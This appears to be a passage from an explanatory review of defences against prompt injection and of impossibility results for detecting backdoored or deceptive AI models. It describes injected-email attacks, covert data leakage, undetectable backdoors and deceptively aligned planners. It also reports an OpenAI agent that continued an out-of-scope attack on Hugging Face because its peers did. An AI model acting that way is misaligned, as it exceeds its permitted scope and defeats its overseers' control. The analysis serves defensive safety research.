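These results do not prove that a good enough classifier is impossible. Researchers began limiting what agents may do for practical reasons, as computer security had done before them. In June 2025, 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere published designs that deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Willison's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) quotes their view that the added security is worth the lost usefulness. A year later, a researcher from the software security organisation OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, *Prompt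 Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026).

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented a system called CaMeL in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. Willison illustrates it with a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

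1. A "privileged" language model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a plan in the form of a short program, which gets the last email, extracts Bob's address from it and sends a reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches tags to each piece of data to record where the data came from and who may read it. The email's tag marks it as untrusted.
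3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the email and extracts the address. This model has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address. The address inherits the email's tag.
4. Before each action, the interpreter applies a policy that someone has written for that tool. In this example, the policy allows the agent to send messages only to trusted recipients. If the address is not one that the user already trusts, the system can ask the user for approval.

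Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's files to a stranger. The privileged model never receives this instruction, and the plan has no step that forwards files. The instruction might still cause the quarantined model to return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. An earlier design that Willison proposed in 2023 had the two models but no tags, so it would have sent the reminder to the stranger. In CaMeL, the tag shows that the address came from the email, so the interpreter blocks the reminder.

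The interpreter never has to decide whether the email contains an attack. It is a monitor of the kind Schneider analysed, but it tracks each piece of data separately. CaMeL can therefore still send messages that do not use the untrusted data, whereas Schneider's example rule blocked every message after a program had read a secret file.

### The cost in completed tasks

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks with simulated tools, such as banking and messaging apps. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. *AgentSys* (2026) found that CaMeL reduced the success rate of attacks from 30.66% to zero on agents running GPT-4o-mini.

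None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the true success rate could still be almost 0.5%. At that rate, an attacker with 300 independent attempts would have about a three in four chance of succeeding at least once. The design is a better reason for confidence than the record, because if the policy is right, it does not matter how cleverly the attacker words the instruction. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective overall of the ten defences they compared.

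They also found that CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of five models. In *AgentSys*, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell from 63.54% to 29.97% with CaMeL. In *SecureClaw*, CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. SecureClaw lets the model choose its next step after seeing each result, and it blocked nearly all attacks. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a much higher completion rate of 67% from CaMeL's developers. The lower figures all come from developers of rival defences, and the choice of model also affects the results, so it is uncertain how much CaMeL reduces task completion. The reduction may be larger outside AgentDojo. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several defences on more open-ended tasks and found that all those running on GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks than an undefended agent.

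Some loss is unavoidable, because an agent can't plan certain tasks without reading untrusted text. Ma and colleagues give the example of a request to do everything on a to-do list at a given web address. The agent would have to take its plan from the list, which CaMeL prevents. Such tasks are also the most dangerous. On an undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the text, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two groups of more precisely specified tasks. Some of the tasks CaMeL can't do would therefore be hard to do safely anyway.

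### Successors that plan further ahead

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner must write the whole plan before the agent looks at the screen, so the plan includes branches for the different things the screen might show. Plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

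They tested this version on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without isolation. With isolation, 57% of the tasks were completed in at least one of five attempts, but only 28% on the first attempt. The 57% is relevant only if someone can pick out the attempt that worked. Success depended mainly on the model that wrote the plan, so isolation may lower the success rate less as models improve.

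CaMeL checks actions against its policies one at a time, just before each one runs, so an agent may do a lot of work before the interpreter refuses the last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before the agent uses any tool. It turns the plan into a finite map of the orders in which the steps could run, then uses a standard verification tool to test rules against that map. For example, a rule might allow an agent to cut a computer off from the network only after a security team has approved. If any route through the plan breaks the rule, the verification tool returns that route, and the planning model uses it to repair the plan.

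This check avoids the problem that Rice's theorem poses for programs in general. Plans cannot contain arbitrary loops, and the map treats each permitted loop as repeating an unknown number of times, so the checker rejects some safe plans but does not miss violations that depend on how often a loop runs. It can also test whether something will eventually happen, such as the agent closing every ticket it opens, which Schneider's monitors cannot enforce. The developers require the language model to write its plan as a short program that software can check, though nobody has verified the model itself. This approach is close to what CSER recommended in its reply to Alfonseca and colleagues.

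### Harm within the permitted actions

All of these systems depend on someone writing good policies. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this themselves, and add that users who are constantly asked for approval may start approving everything. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security start-up, point out that a large organisation may have hundreds of tools, each with its own policy, and that these policies can become inconsistent. They also note that CaMeL trusts the user's request, although an attacker might have persuaded the user to include something harmful in it.

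A plan can also leak data without breaking a policy. If it repeats a harmless web request a number of times equal to a secret value, anyone who can count the requests learns that value. This is one of Lampson's covert channels, and CaMeL does not close it automatically.

An attacker may also do harm using only permitted actions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes 14 cases, 78% of one group of attacks, in which the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user's task required. If the task involves changing a scheduled payment, a rule about types of action cannot separate the right change from the wrong one. CaMeL's tags help by showing where the new amount came from. But if the user has asked the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the amount is supposed to come from that file, and an attacker may have edited the file.

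Foerster and colleagues found a similar gap in their own system. Most of its plans for using the web include a step that closes cookie notices, so a fake notice inside an advertisement could lead the agent to an attacker's website. They tried two further checks, but attacks got past both. They had left out CaMeL's policies because a click at a given screen position has no fixed meaning for a policy to refer to.

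CaMeL's most serious limit for alignment is that it trusts the privileged model. A backdoored or deceptively aligned planner could write the stranger's address into the plan. CaMeLoT trusts values that the planner writes, so its check on recipients would not stop the message. A fixed list of approved recipients would stop it, because the list applies no matter who wrote the plan.

The danger from the agent itself is real. Großmann quotes an investigation by the evaluator METR into an attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Separating the plan from untrusted data does not help when the agent comes up with the harmful idea itself, but withholding network access might.

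### When nothing the agent sees can settle the question

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. In one of their examples, the sender of an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no hidden instruction for a classifier to find, but the agent should process the refund only if the claim is true, since otherwise it would be helping a fraud.

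The theorem compares a situation in which an action is appropriate with one that an attacker has made look identical to the agent. The agent therefore acts with the same probability p in both. It helps the attacker with probability p and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. The limit is statistical, so more computing power would not help.

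The theorem applies only if two such situations exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that it does not show they exist in every deployment. If the agent can look up the approval in the company's records, it sees different evidence in the two cases and can tell them apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect some ambiguity to remain because attackers can invent unlimited stories, while each way of verifying claims covers only some of them. That is plausible for an agent that works entirely alone. A company can also choose which error to risk. If a fraudulent refund costs $5,000 and a manager's review costs $10, the company can send every unverified claim to a manager, which delays genuine refunds but does not refuse them.

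Their experiments are strong evidence against relying on detection. Two classifiers examined 8,400 emails, half of which falsely claimed that the user had authorised the assistant to act. Their AUROC scores were 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5. In another test, an assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to decide for itself whether to send an email that the user had not asked for. The original attack emails worked less than 1% of the time. When a second copy of the same model played the attacker and revised the emails over several rounds, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios.

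That assistant did not use CaMeL. CaMeL would have turned a request for a summary into a plan with no step for sending email, so the false authorisation would have had no effect. A genuine authorisation in the same email would also have had no effect, which is the drawback the theorem describes.

Stating limits explicitly also helped in an experiment that combined authorised and unauthorised requests in one email thread. GPT-5.4 sent unauthorised messages to outsiders in 34% of cases when its instructions did not mention such messages, and in none when the instructions said such messages needed approval. For GPT-5.2, the rate fell from 65% to 12%. A model can still ignore an instruction in its prompt, so such an instruction is less reliable than a rule that separate software enforces.

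### Guaranteed safe AI

CaMeL can guarantee that untrusted data does not reach certain actions, but not that the permitted actions are harmless. David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious kind of guarantee in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A system that meets their definition comes with a quantitative guarantee of safety, which rests on three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
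- a safety specification, which states the property the system must have;
- a verifier, which provides a proof, a bound on the probability of failure or a comparable assurance that the system meets the specification in that world model.

For example, suppose an AI system controls a pump that fills a 1,000-litre tank. In the world model, the pump adds at most 10 litres a second and at least 2 litres a second drain out. The specification is that the tank never overflows. Each second the controller reads the level and runs the pump for the next second only if the level is below 992 litres. The level can then rise by at most 8 litres before the next reading, so the verifier can prove that the tank never overflows.

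If the drain gets blocked, the level can rise by 10 litres in a second, from 991 to 1,001, and the tank overflows even though the proof contains no mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend making the world model cautious where possible. Here, the designer could assume that nothing drains out and lower the threshold to 990 litres, but only if someone has thought of the blocked drain.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024), Andrew Dickson argued that this problem is much worse outside simple examples. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules from which a verifier could derive what will happen. Even with such rules, the verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to collect. Dickson added that engineers had understood these limits for decades, and he was puzzled that leading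 advocates of verification for AI safety had mostly dismissed them.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objected in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that some proposals for guarantees about biology would require roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write formally verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. One reason is that developers who built only such software could not compete with those building generally capable AI.

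The 2024 proposal partly anticipates Dickson's objection. It does not require a complete model of the world, and the detail needed depends on the specification and on how people will use the system. The objection is therefore strongest against specifications such as "never helps anyone create a pathogen", where the harm depends on biology and on what people do. It is much weaker when the system interacts only with software or a computer chip, because engineers wrote the rules these follow. CaMeLoT works because it has to model only a short program and the tools the program calls.

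### What became of the programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a programme called Safeguarded AI, initially under Dalrymple, to put these ideas into practice. Part of the programme was to pay for machine learning research towards a general-purpose method of building AI systems with guarantees. In November 2025, ARIA explained why it had stopped selecting a team for this work (ARIA, 2025). Based on a trend across the last four or five leading models, staff expected ordinary progress in AI to provide many of the necessary capabilities soon, so they had concluded that they would probably choose none of the applicants.

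ARIA made the decision because AI was improving faster than expected, so it is not evidence against guaranteed safe AI. But the programme did give up its most direct attempt to build the whole method, and ARIA moved the effort into the programme's software tools. In 2026, under a new director, Nora Ammann, the programme shifted towards applications, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely starting points. Dickson's objection is weakest in these fields.

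## When a result should redirect effort, and how results are overread

Constraints can stop a system from completing some tasks, as they did with CaMeL, so a developer needs a good reason to spend money on them instead of on better detectors. An impossibility theorem can be that reason, but only if its conditions match the developer's situation.

### The cases compared

| Result | Kind of limit | What the detector gets | Is the flaw's maker an adversary? | Assumption | What escapes the result |
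|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem, applied to harm or alignment | Undecidable | All the code | Not necessarily | None | Programs designed for easy checking; checkers that reject some good programs |
| Virus detection | Undecidable | All the code | Yes | None | Scanners that accept some false alarms |
| Verifying ReLU networks | Computational | All the weights | No | P ≠ NP | Many small networks with narrow properties |
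| Signature-check backdoor (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Computational | Queries only | Yes, the trainer | One-way functions exist | Reading the weights |
| Random-feature backdoors (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Computational | All the weights | Yes, the trainer | Lattice problems or planted clique are hard | Random numbers that the client supplies |
| Deep-network backdoor (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Statistical | All the weights of one network | Yes, the trainer | None for concealment; hard lattice problems for the key's value | Random numbers that the client supplies; networks that train their first layer |
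| Runtime detection in circuits | Computational | The code and the suspect input | Yes | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | The training record; classes of function that are easy to learn |
| Prompt filters | Computational | The prompt, with far less computation than the model | Yes, the user | Time-lock puzzles exist | Filters with more computation; probes inside the model |
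| Behavioural tests | Statistical | Behaviour in a finite set of situations | Not necessarily | Two possible models differ only outside the tests | Evidence from inside the model |
| Fixed policies against prompt injection | Statistical | Everything the agent sees | Yes, whoever wrote the text | An attack and a genuine request look identical | Company records; human review |

Most entries in the last column give the defender something the theorem assumes it lacks, such as the weights, the training record or control of the random numbers. Others let the checker make an error that the theorem does not allow, and hardly any offer a cleverer algorithm. A developer should therefore find out whether it can get the missing evidence, or tolerate the error, before it gives up on detection.

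### When to move effort

A theorem is a good reason to move effort from detection to constraint if four conditions hold:

1. The threat matches the adversary in the theorem.
2. The detector has no more access than the theorem allows.
3. A single miss would be unacceptable.
4. The proposed constraint does not itself depend on recognising harm.

Readers can easily overlook whether the adversary a result assumes matches the one they face. Kaneko sorted published backdoors by how the secret gets into the model. Those with cryptographic guarantees all rely on tampering with the random numbers, changing the model directly, or choosing the function outright. An attacker who can only poison training data can do none of these.

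Kaneko's main experiment shows that hiding a backdoor from defenders can also prevent the attacker from installing it. The trigger rule depended on a list of 16 numbers. When it used only one secret position in the list, the attacked models learned it with 86–94% accuracy, and defenders with the same number of labelled examples reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. When it combined all 16 positions using secret weights, both scored about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues had also expected that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably be detectable. The 2022 theorems therefore give a company mainly worried about poisoned web pages little reason to stop searching for backdoors.

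The defender's access is sometimes negotiable. A bank that receives only finished weights is in the position the white-box theorems describe, but it could insist on supplying the random numbers. In Kaneko's case, the defender needs examples of triggers. Given the model and the bad output, an existing search tool found good enough examples when a trigger required up to eight phrases at once, but most attempts failed with ten.

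Whether a single miss is acceptable depends on how much harm it can do. A spam filter can miss a message every day with little consequence, but an agent that can empty a company's account can't be allowed one mistake. Großmann adds that rare failures matter more when people use a system millions of times, when a failing system can copy itself, or when competition favours the behaviour that causes the failures.

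The last condition excludes many measures that sound like constraints. For example, a rule against harmful actions brings back the original problem because enforcing it requires a detector, whereas a rule that the agent may pay only five named suppliers can be enforced without one.

The bank that bought Snoogle's classifier could meet all four conditions. Snoogle controlled the training, the bank has only the weights, and one fraudulent loan of $10 million might ruin it. The bank could let the classifier approve loans of up to $20,000, with a daily total of $1 million, and have staff decide the rest. Software can enforce both limits without detecting which applications are triggers. With the limits in place, Snoogle's customers could take at most $1 million a day through automatic approvals.

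The backdoor theorems are a weak reason for a developer worried about deceptive alignment in its own model to abandon detection, because they assume an adversary and the developer has the training record. Limiting the model's permissions may still be wise, but the better reason to do so is that real attempts at detection have failed, as in the sandbagging game.

### How much an undetectable share matters

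Suppose 1% of models are flawed, and a detector catches 80% of the flawed ones and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. Of 10,000 models, 100 are flawed. The detector passes 20 of these and 9,405 clean models, so a model that passes has about a 0.2% chance of being flawed, down from 1% before the test.

If a tenth of the flaws are undetectable, 10 flawed models will pass even if the detector catches all the others, so the risk that a passing model is flawed can't fall below about 0.1%.

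| Share of flawed models caught | Flawed models that pass, out of 100 | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 0.84% |
| 80% | 20 | 0.21% |
| 90% (all the detectable ones) | 10 | 0.11% |

The table also suggests when to switch from improving detection to constraining models. A developer whose detector catches only 20% of flaws could remove most of its remaining risk by improving the detector, even though some flaws are undetectable. If the detector already catches 80%, improving it as far as possible would only halve the risk. A constraint that halved the chance of serious harm from every flawed model would reduce risk by the same amount and would probably be easier to achieve.

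The theorems show that undetectable flaws can exist, but they do not establish what share of flaws are undetectable. That share depends on who makes the flaws and how. If a detector caught 80% of the flaws in a representative sample, at most 20% could be undetectable. Nobody has such a sample, because researchers planted nearly all the flaws used in experiments. The share may also grow as detectors improve, since attackers who know that ordinary backdoors get caught have more reason to use cryptographic ones.

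One detector may catch a flaw that another misses. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes a model trained to be consistently misaligned, so that its bad behaviour did not conflict with what it represented as right. Probes missed it because they respond to internal conflict. This is a limit of current probes, and a different kind of evidence might expose the same model.

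A second detector helps less if it misses the same flaws as the first. If two detectors each catch 80% and their misses are independent, only about 4 of the 100 flawed models pass both, and the risk falls to about 0.04%. If instead neither can detect a tenth of the flaws, and their other misses are independent, about 11 pass and the risk is about 0.12%. The second detector then reduces the risk by about two fifths, compared with about four fifths if all the misses were independent.

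### Four overreadings

The lack of a general method does not mean that there is no method for a particular system, though the wording of papers can suggest that it does. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can plant certain backdoors that no efficient detector finds, but they write in their introduction that, under standard assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Microsoft's scanner found most planted backdoors of a simpler kind, which is compatible with the theorem. The name given to a result can also mislead. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list the theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues as "uncontainability", but they describe the impossible task more narrowly, as preventing harm by recognising the machine's intent in advance.

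Another mistake is to treat the worst case as typical. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) proves that checking a policy for safety is coNP-complete, so no efficient algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP. Yao concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is "logically impossible". But the result concerns the hardest policies in a very flexible class, and a developer may never have to check one.

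Yao's other arguments have similar gaps. Yao argues that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules, yet making a model safe would require examples that cover all the rules. But models routinely learn from incomplete examples, so this argument shows at most that nobody can guarantee a perfect result. Yao also argues that safe policies take up zero volume in the space of all policies. But networks whose last layer is all zeros also take up zero volume, and they are easy to build.

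Worst-case reasoning is sometimes appropriate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety researchers must show what a system cannot be made to do, so they learn more from the 0.1% of cases a model fails than from the 99.9% it passes. Großmann argues more narrowly that a general guarantee has to cover the difficult cases. The white-box backdoor theorems assume a malicious trainer, but almost every network such a trainer produces with the backdoor method will evade inspection, so the theorems shouldn't be dismissed as results about rare worst cases.

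People also go wrong when they conclude that a detector provides no evidence because it can't provide certainty. In the calculation above, a pass from an imperfect detector cut the risk from 1% to 0.2%. Rice's theorem does not rule out imperfect detectors like this one. Some theorems do limit how much evidence a detector can provide, and these deserve a different response. For example, no test of a single deep network of the kind Bogdanov and colleagues study can do much better than guessing if the trainer compresses the input enough.

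Finally, a flaw that can't be detected may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that a defender can clean some models without learning whether they contain a backdoor. ARC notes that the noise defence in the 2022 paper might also detect, at runtime, a backdoor that efficient static inspection misses, provided the model's output changes smoothly with its input. The theorems about detection are no reason to think removal will fail. But nobody has proved that either method works for language models, so a buyer can't assume that removal will succeed where detection fails.

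### Dismissing a theorem because its construction is contrived

The opposite error is to ignore a theorem because nobody would build the system in its proof. That objection is fair for flaws that arise by accident, but weak against a malicious trainer, who would build a contrived system to hide a backdoor. A contrived example is also enough to refute a vendor's promise to find every backdoor.

Researchers can also make contrived constructions more natural over time, so a result dismissed as a curiosity may need to be reconsidered. The white-box backdoors of 2022 were for shallow networks, but in 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues planted one in deep networks that use random compression. They were surprised that such an ordinary technique could provide cryptographic security, because that security almost always comes from careful design and small changes can destroy it.

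Large language models are still outside the class the theorem covers, so their developers have good reason to follow this research but not yet to act as if it applied to their models.

It helps to check which unusual condition a proof requires. The signature-check backdoor requires only an input with room for a signature, which many real inputs have. The main theorem about filters requires a model that looks for a puzzle in every prompt, which is much less likely to arise unless someone deliberately builds it.

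### Three views of what to do

Brcic and Yampolskiy reviewed more than 40 impossibility results and conjectures from AI, mathematics, economics and other fields, and sorted them by the mechanism behind the limit: deduction, induction, indistinguishability, trade-offs between goals, and intractability. They concluded that nobody can ever prove a system completely safe, partly because deduction has limits and partly because nobody knows the axioms of the physical world. But they also concluded that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, and recommended keeping people involved and making actions reversible.

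Their survey marks several of the results as unproved and finds that some are too specific or depend on unstated assumptions. One example is Yampolskiy's own argument that people cannot control a superior intelligence. The survey points out that the proof concerns perfect control by explicit orders, and would apply equally to controlling another person or oneself. People work together despite this limit, so the proof alone is not enough to judge how dangerous an AI would be.

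Accepting a small error rate avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem, but it does not help against the white-box backdoors of 2022, which no efficient detector can identify appreciably better than by guessing. A probabilistic guarantee against those backdoors has to come from something other than detection, such as control of the random numbers used in training. Reversible actions are useful in either case because they reduce the harm when detection fails.

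Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that works on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda argued that no current approach, including interpretability, is likely to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligence. Nanda had once favored relying on interpretability for this. The usual argument for doing so is that a deceptive model would find it much harder to fake its internal processes than its answers. Nanda replied that interpretability also has serious problems, including errors in its best tools. Nanda tentatively suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A detector working alone could meet that standard only if it missed at most one catastrophic flaw in a thousand.

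Nanda instead proposes combining several imperfect defences, in which interpretability is valuable because it may catch what other methods miss. Nanda later told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that probes had turned out to be a simple, boring technique that works. By December 2025, according to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda's team had moved from trying to understand models completely towards methods it could test on current models.

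This is sensible advice for a developer looking for accidental flaws. The case for it rests on experience with the tools and a forecast about research, not on a theorem, and Nanda acknowledged being unable to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve. The cryptographic theorems reveal a weakness in any portfolio made up only of detectors, because a backdoor that evades every efficient inspection of the weights will evade ten such inspections too. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* observed that AI control researchers, who try to get safe work out of models they do not trust, mostly rely on things the model cannot do. A portfolio that includes such limits has some protection against flaws that all its detectors miss.

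Großmann goes further and doubts that solving alignment should be the main goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants AI development to stop until alignment is solved. Großmann objects that this treats alignment as a problem with a permanent solution, when values, institutions and AI systems keep changing one another. He recommends investing now in making society more resilient, monitoring the effects of AI continuously and keeping the people who deploy agents accountable for them.

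The title of Großmann's paper, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, is stronger than its argument. By "not solvable" he means that nobody can guarantee alignment across open-ended uses, and he accepts that narrow problems may be solvable. The impossibility results support that limited claim, but they have no bearing on whether alignment would be sufficient. He argues separately that it would not be, because well-behaved agents can produce bad results together. In one study he cites, groups of agents built from models trained to follow Claude's constitution met business goals better than single agents did, but their solutions followed the constitution's ethical principles less well. He acknowledges that none of the studies he cites shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

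Großmann's example of public institutions is more persuasive. Few people used to write hundreds of comments or applications because it took so much work, but AI makes it easy. Each submission may be perfectly acceptable, so a detector of flawed models would not flag a problem, yet together they can overwhelm an office set up for submissions written by people. His proposal to watch for such effects and respond quickly still requires someone to recognise the harm, whereas a limit on the number of submissions per person would not.
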